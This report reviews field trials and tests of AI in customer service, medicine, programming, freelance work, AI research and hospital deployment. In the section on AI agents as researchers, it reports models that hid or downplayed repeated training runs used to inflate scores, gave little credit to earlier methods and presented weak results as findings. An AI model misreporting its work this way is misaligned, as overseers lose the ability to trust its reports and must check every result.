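The best-known independent evidence that generative AI improves customer service comes from a study of software that advises human agents. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that gave them a chat assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better service, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service.

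Agents got the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Klarna's and Commonwealth Bank's published figures don't allow that comparison. The researchers also measured issues resolved rather than chats closed. The study does not show that a chatbot could do as well alone, because a human read every suggestion before a customer saw it. An agent who knew Air Canada's refund policy could have corrected the chatbot's answer before Moffatt bought a ticket.

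## General-purpose models in field trials

The support agents in that study knew their company's business and could reject a bad suggestion. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms usually can't reject bad suggestions, and they also have to work out what to tell it. Both groups may use the same frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), so a single test score does not show which group the model will help.

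### Medical advice for the public

The heise online article *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o get near-perfect results in tests of medical knowledge, and that health authorities are considering chatbots as patients' first point of contact. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran an Oxford-led randomised trial to find out what happens when ordinary people use such models.

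Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* describes a study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, for example see a GP or go to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that people who used a chatbot made no better decisions than the control group, and did far worse than the models alone had done in standard tests. Participants often did not know which facts to give the chatbot. Slight changes in a question could produce very different answers, and many answers mixed good advice with bad. In 30 conversations that the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete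 or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026).

An invented example shows how these problems add up. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice to 95% of the people who tell it the important facts, and to nobody else. It would score 95% on a test that supplied all the facts. If 600 of 1,000 people mention those facts, 570 get the right advice. If 80% of those 570 pick that advice out of the rest of the answer and follow it, 456 make the right decision.

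Perfecting the model's medical knowledge would help only 24 more people, while improving its questions so that 900 people gave the important facts would help 228 more.

All three models in the trial date from 2024, so the result may not hold for a model from late 2026. Newer models have better medical knowledge, but in the example, asking about missing facts matters more. Testing whether the result still holds would take another trial with people, because Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations fail to predict the difficulties real users have. Their participants were also acting out a case written by a doctor. Real patients might work harder to get a good answer, but they would have to notice their symptoms themselves.

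### The same model in Nairobi clinics

GPT-4o did help in Kenya, where clinicians used it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It reads the patient's record during the visit and warns the clinician of possible mistakes. About half of the 106 clinicians had it, and the study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the records:

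| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of Kenya's primary care. Clinics where errors are rarer would have less to gain from the tool.

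AI Consult avoided much of what went wrong in the Oxford trial. The software automatically sent the model the patient's record and a summary of relevant clinical guidelines, so nobody had to decide what to tell it. The person reading the answer had medical training and had examined the patient.

Penda had already tried a version that clinicians had to open themselves. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and rated 85 of the outputs 4 or 5 out of 5 and none as harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions.

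Penda therefore changed how the tool gave advice. The new version runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, and it interrupts only for serious concerns. Penda had first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Testing also revealed a fault: closing one warning could trigger another. The tool's effect grew after Penda began encouraging staff to use it.

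The benefit may be smaller than it appears. Employees of Penda and OpenAI ran the study. The physicians judged written records, and the tool comments on those same records, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. An earlier system at Penda, which used fixed rules and no AI, had also helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, alongside other quality work.

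In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and the study had too few patients for that even if all of them had replied. The tool may therefore have improved patients' health without the study being able to show it.

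### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with programmers, who can test what a model gives them. The researchers ran it for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, which were mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

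The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval for this increase runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown was probably real but may have been slight.

An earlier trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. The researchers gave 96 Google engineers one complex task, and those with AI features finished about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. Progress in AI cannot explain the difference, because the Google tools were older. The Google engineers did a task the researchers set, whereas METR's developers worked on code they already knew well.

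Knowing the code matters because checking takes time. Suppose a programmer could do a task alone in h minutes, and needs c minutes to instruct an AI tool and check its work. If the tool succeeds with probability s, and the programmer does the task by hand when it fails, the average time is c + (1 − s)h. The tool saves time only if s is greater than c/h. If instructing and checking take 30 minutes and the task takes 60 minutes by hand, the tool has to succeed more than half the time. An expert who could do the same task in 40 minutes saves time only if the tool succeeds more than 75% of the time.

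A moderate improvement in the tool can therefore turn a loss of time into a saving. At a success rate of 65%, the task takes the expert 10% longer on average with the tool than without it, and at 85% it takes 10% less time.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% said they had kept certain tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer never finished a task assigned as "AI disallowed". A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made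 these selection problems worse.

A study can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. A developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. If five of them took nine hours each with AI and the other five took two, the total would fall from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer kept the two-hour tasks out of the study, the researchers would measure a saving of only 10%. The real bias was probably smaller, since METR thinks it affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

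Asking people directly does not solve the problem. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey respondents were different people and were estimating value rather than speed, but the trial is a good reason to discount their answers. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR (2025) had already suspected that the slowdown might not hold generally, and considered it safer to conclude that people estimate their own speedup poorly.

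### Freelance projects and office work

The programmers could step in when the AI went wrong. Other tests ask a model to finish the whole job alone. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a set of real freelance projects, which include floor plans, 3D models, animated advertisements and data analysis. There are 240 of them, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share that passes is the automation rate, and the best score has risen quickly:

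| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure is from Anthropic's published comparisons, as Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 20.8%.

Better test conditions explain part of the rise up to July. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each model could use more than 30 professional applications. A separate AI agent criticised the work so the model could revise it, which improved the results, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A company that gave Fable 5 a smaller budget and no critic would probably get worse work from it.

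GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% is surprisingly low for a model that scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and has helped solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. One reason for the gap is that clients need every part of a project to be right. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Models can also make mistakes on real projects that they cannot make on exam questions. Among the failures Scale AI analysed when the index came out, 36% involved incomplete work, such as cut-off videos, and 18% involved corrupt files or the wrong format.

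Epoch AI, a research group, saw a similar gap when it tried models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. It gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average of 65% on Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) describes a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is demanding, and a model that falls short of it may still save an employee time.

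Models may also do better on tasks that have been public for a while. Mercor, a data company, wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. Mercor lists scores of 86.0% for Grok 4.6 and 78.6% for Fable 5 on the public tasks. On the new ones, Grok 4.6 scored 61.8% and Fable 5 scored 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but a buyer who compared the two models on their public scores would have chosen the one that did worse on the new tasks.

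Checking the models' work is a problem here too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on older models. On newer models, it was more generous than the humans, giving GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% against their 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8% against their 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The AI graders in the Nairobi study were also more generous than the physicians, finding a 22% reduction in treatment errors where the physicians found 13%.

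The break-even rule for programmers also applies to clients. A client who tries an AI agent first, and hires a freelancer if it fails, saves money only if running and checking the agent costs less than the success rate times the freelancer's price. For a $200 project, that limit is about $32 at Fable 5's success rate and $83 at Fable 5.2's. For a project at the average price of $633, it is about $100 and $261. These figures assume that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. That may be wrong, although the Center for AI Safety found that success does not fall on projects that take humans longer. A model that fails most projects could still be worth trying on expensive ones, as long as the client can recognise a failure at little cost.

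Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients. Its tasks are also well defined and largely self-contained, as *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out, whereas in most jobs someone first has to work out what the task is.

### AI agents as AI researchers

Much of the work in research is figuring out what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do this, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing power. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

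The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas close to the human authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and then presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. Both final papers broke the conference's technical requirements.

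The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and got good advice. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Better feedback would probably not have helped much, because the agents lacked the judgment to change course.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They chose this method because a conference acceptance can be weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and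 announce only the ones that are accepted.

Epoch AI used a more measurable goal. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and that Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Sol achieved 35% on a more generous measure, but its method made training much slower.

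The models' reports on their work were misleading. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also gave too little credit to earlier methods they had drawn on.

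It is unclear whether the models meant to deceive anyone, but either way Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. Misleading reports make results take more work to check, so under the break-even rule a model has to succeed more often before it is worth using. They also make missed failures more likely, and the rule does not count those.

### When field evidence understates a model

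Field trials correct inflated test scores, but they can also make a current model look worse than it is. Recruiting people, running a trial and publishing it can take longer than a model stays current. The Oxford trial came out in February 2026 and tested models from 2024. METR's first programming trial ended in June 2025, and during that year many developers moved from editors with AI suggestions to agents that carry out whole tasks. The later tools were more accurate and also changed how people worked.

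The Remote Labor Index shows how fast a result can go out of date. Its best score doubled about every three months between October 2025 and November 2026. The November score was 16 times the first result and more than twice the July result. The score cannot keep doubling, since it cannot exceed 100%, but for now a figure without a date and a model version is of little use.

Findings about people and workplaces will probably stay true for longer. Patients will still leave out facts they do not know are important, and clinicians will still dislike reversing a plan they have just explained. A stronger model would not necessarily make a better product, either. Penda designed its tool so that switching to a newer model would be easy, but found that fast answers mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because advice was useless once the clinician had moved on.

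Rerunning an old test on a new model can mislead in the other direction. By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had probably been trained on the paper whose technique they were supposed to invent. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique without mentioning its source. Its version still did not match the original. The result is evidence of how well the model can carry out an idea, but the test no longer measured invention. Kirgis and colleagues will need new unpublished papers for each round.

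Studies can also miss benefits that they don't measure. The Remote Labor Index counts a nearly finished project as a failure, although a freelancer might complete it in an hour. A trial that times programming tasks doesn't capture better documentation or work that nobody would have attempted without AI, and METR's developers reported both. In Nairobi, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Clinicians had apparently learned to avoid the mistakes, or at least to write records that didn't trigger the warning, which no test of the model alone could have detected.

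Comparisons between people with and without a tool are also becoming harder to arrange. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. A developer who now refuses to do a single task without AI is unlikely to accept a month without it, so METR expects that the second design would make recruitment even more selective.

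## What the cases share and which tests would have exposed them

Trials like METR's are hard to run, but much simpler tests would have exposed most of the failures at IBM, Epic, Workado and the other organisations. Usually somebody already had evidence of the problem. For each case, the table gives an early sign of the problem, though perhaps not the first, and the simplest test that would have revealed it.

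| Case | Claim | Gap | Early evidence | Who had it | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD Anderson's Watson project | Would advise on cancer treatment | Never ready for patients | No access to current records | The hospital | A silent run on current patients |
| Watson for Oncology | Agrees with experts in most cases | Reflected one US hospital's preferences | Unsafe advice and complaints in 2017 | IBM | Invented cases checked against local guidelines |
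| Epic's first sepsis model | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Predicted what doctors already suspected | Late alerts in a 2019 study | Epic and a Colorado health system | Two weeks of local admissions |
| nH Predict | Helps plan care, while physicians decide | Estimates may act as limits (disputed) | Staff targets tied to the estimates | naviHealth | Hiding the estimates for a random half of patients |
| Medicare's WISeR trial | Faster, more accurate reviews | Unfinished software, and pay that rewards denials | A vendor's warning before launch | CMS and Innovaccer | Trial requests sent through each website |
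| Pieces | Severe errors in under 1 in 100,000 summaries | Unknown | The company's own checks | Pieces | Doctors reading a random sample of unflagged summaries |
| Workado | 98.3% accuracy | Accurate only on academic text | Poor results on other text | The students who built the model, and their readers | 200 AI-written samples |
| Evolv | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Cannot do both at one setting | Missed knives in a test | Evolv and the test centre | Ten passes with a hidden knife |
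| Klarna | Work of 700 agents, with equal satisfaction | Cost cuts lowered quality | Service records | Klarna | Sending a random tenth of customers to staff |
| Commonwealth Bank | 2,000 fewer calls a week, so 45 jobs could go | Total workload was rising | Overtime | The bank and its staff | A few months of total call figures |
| Air Canada | Customers can rely on the chatbot (implied) | Wrong refund policy | A customer's refund request | Air Canada | Comparing answers with the policy pages |

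No court has found that nH Predict influenced denials, and nobody has published an independent error rate for Pieces. In those two rows, the test would show whether there was a gap.

The early evidence about Workado and Epic was public, but it was in papers that few customers would have read. In most of the other cases, only the seller or the organisation using the system had the evidence. Buyers and the public often needed access to existing results more than they needed a new test.

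### When accuracy is not the problem

Comparing a system's answers with correct ones would have caught Workado's missed texts, Epic's missed sepsis cases and Air Canada's wrong refund policy. It might not have caught what the plaintiffs allege about naviHealth. Suppose ten patients in a nursing facility have similar records, but five need 14 days of care and five need 20. An estimate of 17 days for all ten is right on average and may be the best the data allow. If managers treat it as a limit, five patients lose three days of care they need.

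Under the payment terms of Medicare's WISeR trial, vendors earn a share of the savings, so they gain from denying doubtful requests. Testing before launch could miss the effect of this incentive, because a vendor that knows CMS is testing its software has reason to judge requests carefully. CMS would therefore have to measure wrong denials both before launch and in live use, when the payment terms apply.

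Nor would an accuracy test have prevented Commonwealth Bank's mistake over staffing, because its voice bot may have worked as designed.

In cases like these, it helps to ask who gains from a mistake and whether anyone counts such mistakes. CVS saved money, at least in the short run, when it wrongly denied a request, and its error measure included only wrong approvals.

### The sequence of tests

Medical researchers usually start with tests that are cheap and put no patient at risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, proposes six stages for models that help doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs. The developer carries out the first while building the model, and a buyer can run the other five or ask to see the results.

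A retrospective external validation runs the finished model on a hospital's old records and compares its scores with what happened to the patients. It may take an analyst only a few weeks, and it shows whether the model ranks local patients as well as the vendor claims and helps the hospital choose an alert threshold. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from another hospital could have worked badly.

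Tests on old records can mislead because the records include information that was not available when the model would have made its prediction. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, warns that researchers may use such information to choose test patients. For example, a study of a model that scores patients on arrival might exclude everyone who went home within a day, but hospital staff could not identify those patients on arrival.

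A silent trial avoids this because the model has to work with whatever data arrive, when they arrive. It takes longer, since someone has to connect the model to live records and then wait for outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial of a length-of-stay model at a London children's hospital, covering 1,052 admissions.

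Developers who use a silent trial to repair a model need new patients to test the repair. After fixing the image format, Kwong and colleagues retrained their kidney model and ran a second silent trial on 202 other patients, in which the AUC was about 0.91. At the threshold they had chosen, the model flagged 97% of the obstructed kidneys but also nearly half of the others.

Running a model silently is also useful after launch. Wong and colleagues could compare Epic's two models directly because the hospitals kept the first one running in the background after switching to the second. But a silent trial can't show whether staff will ignore good advice, follow bad advice or change how they work, because they never see the output.

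An organisation can test an AI system by introducing it in some wards, branches or offices first and comparing them with those still waiting. If it chooses the order at random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. A staged start can reveal extra paperwork, repeat calls and the effects of a payment scheme. But it also means running two processes at once and delaying any benefit for those who wait. With only a handful of sites, one unusual manager or a local flu outbreak can distort the comparison.

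A full randomised trial randomly assigns enough people or sites to measure the outcome that matters, such as deaths or costs. It gives the best evidence that the system caused a change, but it is the slowest and most expensive test, and its result may not hold for other users or the next version of the product.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use, and it works best if the organisation sets a shutdown rule in advance. Suppose a hospital launches a sepsis model after a silent trial in which 20% of its alerts were correct. Each month a nurse checks 100 random alerts, and the hospital turns the model off if fewer than 10 are correct. If 20% of alerts are still correct, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 0.2% a month. If the share has fallen to 8%, the hospital has about a 72% chance of turning the model off after the first monthly check and a 92% chance of doing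 so within two. At ten minutes per alert, the checks take about 17 hours a month.

This rule would miss a model that had stopped flagging septic patients, so the nurse would also need to check some patients without alerts. It also wouldn't show whether the correct alerts helped anyone. Somebody must have the authority to turn the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire models in practice. Many organisations kept using Epic's first model for years after the Michigan study, although some may have had good local results.

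Few products need every test. A tool that suggests appointment times may need only a short pilot, while one that influences whether a patient gets antibiotics needs much more testing. Running the cheap tests first saves money because a product that fails on old records does not need a trial.

### How many patients Michigan needed

The Michigan researchers tested Epic's first model on 38,455 hospitalisations, but far fewer would have been enough. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which measures how much the result would vary by chance between samples of the same size. For an AUC of A, with m septic patients and n others, it is:

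SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn}

Q₁ is the probability that two random septic patients both score higher than a random patient without sepsis. Q₂ is the probability that one random septic patient scores higher than two random patients without it. A common approximation sets Q₁ to A/(2 − A) and Q₂ to 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUC of 0.63, these come to 0.460 and 0.487, and A² is 0.397. With 100 septic patients and 1,300 others, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.2, 6.2 and 117.0, and add up to about 123.5. Dividing by 130,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.031, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.69. Epic's lowest reported figure, 0.76, is more than four standard errors above the result, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap.

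*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered about 120 admissions a day from 6 December 2018 to 20 October 2019. At that rate, Michigan would have had 1,400 admissions, about 93 of them with sepsis, in 12 days. Two weeks of admissions would have been enough for the test, plus the time to wait for outcomes and decide which patients had sepsis.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of septic patients. Including ten times as many patients without sepsis would lower the standard error only from 0.031 to 0.030. A hospital should therefore plan its test around the number of sepsis cases. A hospital with ten admissions a day and Michigan's sepsis rate would need about five months to collect 100 cases, unless it used old records or pooled its data with other hospitals.

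The definition of sepsis matters even more than the sample size. A hospital that identified cases from billing codes might have got an AUC close to Colorado's 0.73. With 100 septic patients, it could not have told that from 0.76 and might have concluded that Epic's claim was sound.

Testing for a benefit takes far longer than testing for accuracy. Suppose 10% of septic patients die, and a good warning system would lower this to 9%. A trial would need about 13,500 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Michigan had about eight septic patients a day, so it would have needed roughly nine years. Ten hospitals of that size could finish in about a year, but someone would have to organise and pay for the trial.

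### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. In a 2024 survey described in a government brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy. The share that had tested all or most of their models was 71% for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% for bias.

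*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models were not built into their record systems. Of these hospitals, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 53% monitored most or all of them after launch. A third did not test most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch.

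These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. Only about half of those invited answered the survey, and 15% of the respondents in the government brief did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy. A hospital that looked at 50 alerts would count the same as one that repeated the Michigan study. The survey also doesn't show whether hospitals ran the tests before launch, or whether any turned off a model because of a poor result.

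Small and independent hospitals were less likely to report testing. They also see fewer cases, so a test takes them longer. They might benefit most from shared results, but these can't replace a local test when accuracy varies as much between hospitals as it did for Epic's models.

Hospitals are adopting products that are harder to test. The share using generative AI within their record systems rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, 77%, which includes tools outside those systems. The most common use is writing notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital cannot calculate an AUC for a note, so someone has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

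### A system tested before wide use

Swedish researchers tested AI in breast cancer screening much more thoroughly, in a randomised trial called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

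The researchers checked safety after the first 80,033 women, when a clear fall in detection would have been a reason to stop the trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the standard group, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Among all the women in the trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily better. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both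 groups.

The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. News coverage went further, with ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describing a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase. The trial is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

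In raw counts, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Standard screening might have found many of the other extra cancers in a later round, in which case earlier treatment could help. Some may be harmless cancers that women would never have known about, but each of these would still count as a success and raise the measured sensitivity. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

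MASAI tested one AI system in one country, with one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results. That delay is acceptable for a screening programme that will run for decades, but a general-purpose model would be long out of date by then.

### Cases that are known because they failed

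The IBM, Epic and other cases are prominent because something went wrong and someone with access to the evidence published it. Systems that work well rarely lead to lawsuits, and failures inside private companies may never become public. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI systems fail.

Failed deployments alone cannot show that skipping a test makes failure more likely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 purchases fail, and 90 of the 100 failed buyers skipped a silent trial, as did 810 of the 900 successful ones. Anyone who studied only the failures would find that 90% had skipped the trial and might blame the failures on that, although 10% of purchases failed with or without one. A single case can, however, show how a failure happened and whether a particular test would have revealed the problem in time.

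These tests are also easier to think of in hindsight. Once a scanner is known to miss knives, it is easy to suggest ten passes with a hidden knife. Kwong and colleagues probably would not have thought to test whether their model could handle a different image format, but their silent trial exposed the problem because it ran the whole system on ordinary patients. Buyers should therefore prefer tests of that kind to a checklist based on failures in other deployments.

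### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

The best-known figure for how often AI projects fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. The report put company spending on generative AI at $30 billion to $40 billion and said that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors took this as a judgment on AI in general, which was not quite what the research had found.

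The definition of success changes from one statement to the next. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes another passage, in which 5% of "integrated AI pilots" earn millions while most have no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saved $200,000 would not count as earning millions, and might not show up in a large company's accounts. Fortune's original news story, which beSpacific's *MIT report* quotes, describes the 5% as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth. The share of organisations with no return need not match the share of pilots with no measurable effect on profit, or the share of pilots without rapid revenue growth.

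The sample is also a weak basis for a failure rate. Fortune reports that the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 publicly known AI projects. Outsiders can seldom tell from a public announcement whether a project made money, and employees may not know either. BigDATAwire criticises the report for not explaining how it calculated the 95%, and for treating pilots without lasting profit gains as failures even if they did some good.

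Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) argues that the 95% failure rate does not follow from the report's own chart of how many specialised tools get from pilot to production. If 20 of every 100 organisations ran a pilot and 5 reached production, a quarter of the pilots succeeded. The 95% would then include 80 organisations that never ran a pilot. According to BigDATAwire, the report also found that 67% of projects with outside partners and 33% of those built in-house reached deployment. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate unless "failure" means something other than not being deployed. Futuriom quotes Werbach, another critic, calling on MIT NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

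### Better evidence from 2026

Later, larger surveys covered AI's effects on whole companies. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives at representative samples of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), reports that 69% of the firms used AI and 89% had seen no effect on labour productivity in the past three years. The estimated average gain was 0.29%.

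The 89% does not confirm MIT NANDA's figure, because it is not a failure rate. It may include firms that did not use AI. If it does, and none of those firms reported an effect, about 84% of the firms that used AI saw no change. Many successful projects would also have too small an effect to notice in a whole firm's productivity. If AI saves a tenth of the working time of 2% of the staff, the firm's productivity rises by only about 0.2%. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so the figures do not cover the much stronger models released since.

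Executives may also overestimate the gains from AI, as METR's programmers did. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior executives, who credited AI with an average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% elsewhere. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue may instead lag behind real improvements.

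Figures for abandoned projects are easier to interpret, though they do not measure failure either. CIO Dive reports a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence in which the average organisation dropped 46% of its AI trials before production. The share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. A careful buyer should drop a poor product after a cheap trial, and a company that never does so is probably not testing hard enough. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026), a January 2026 podcast on S&P's later results, describes many projects as stuck in limited use and their returns as hard to measure, although companies thought most of the projects were delivering value.

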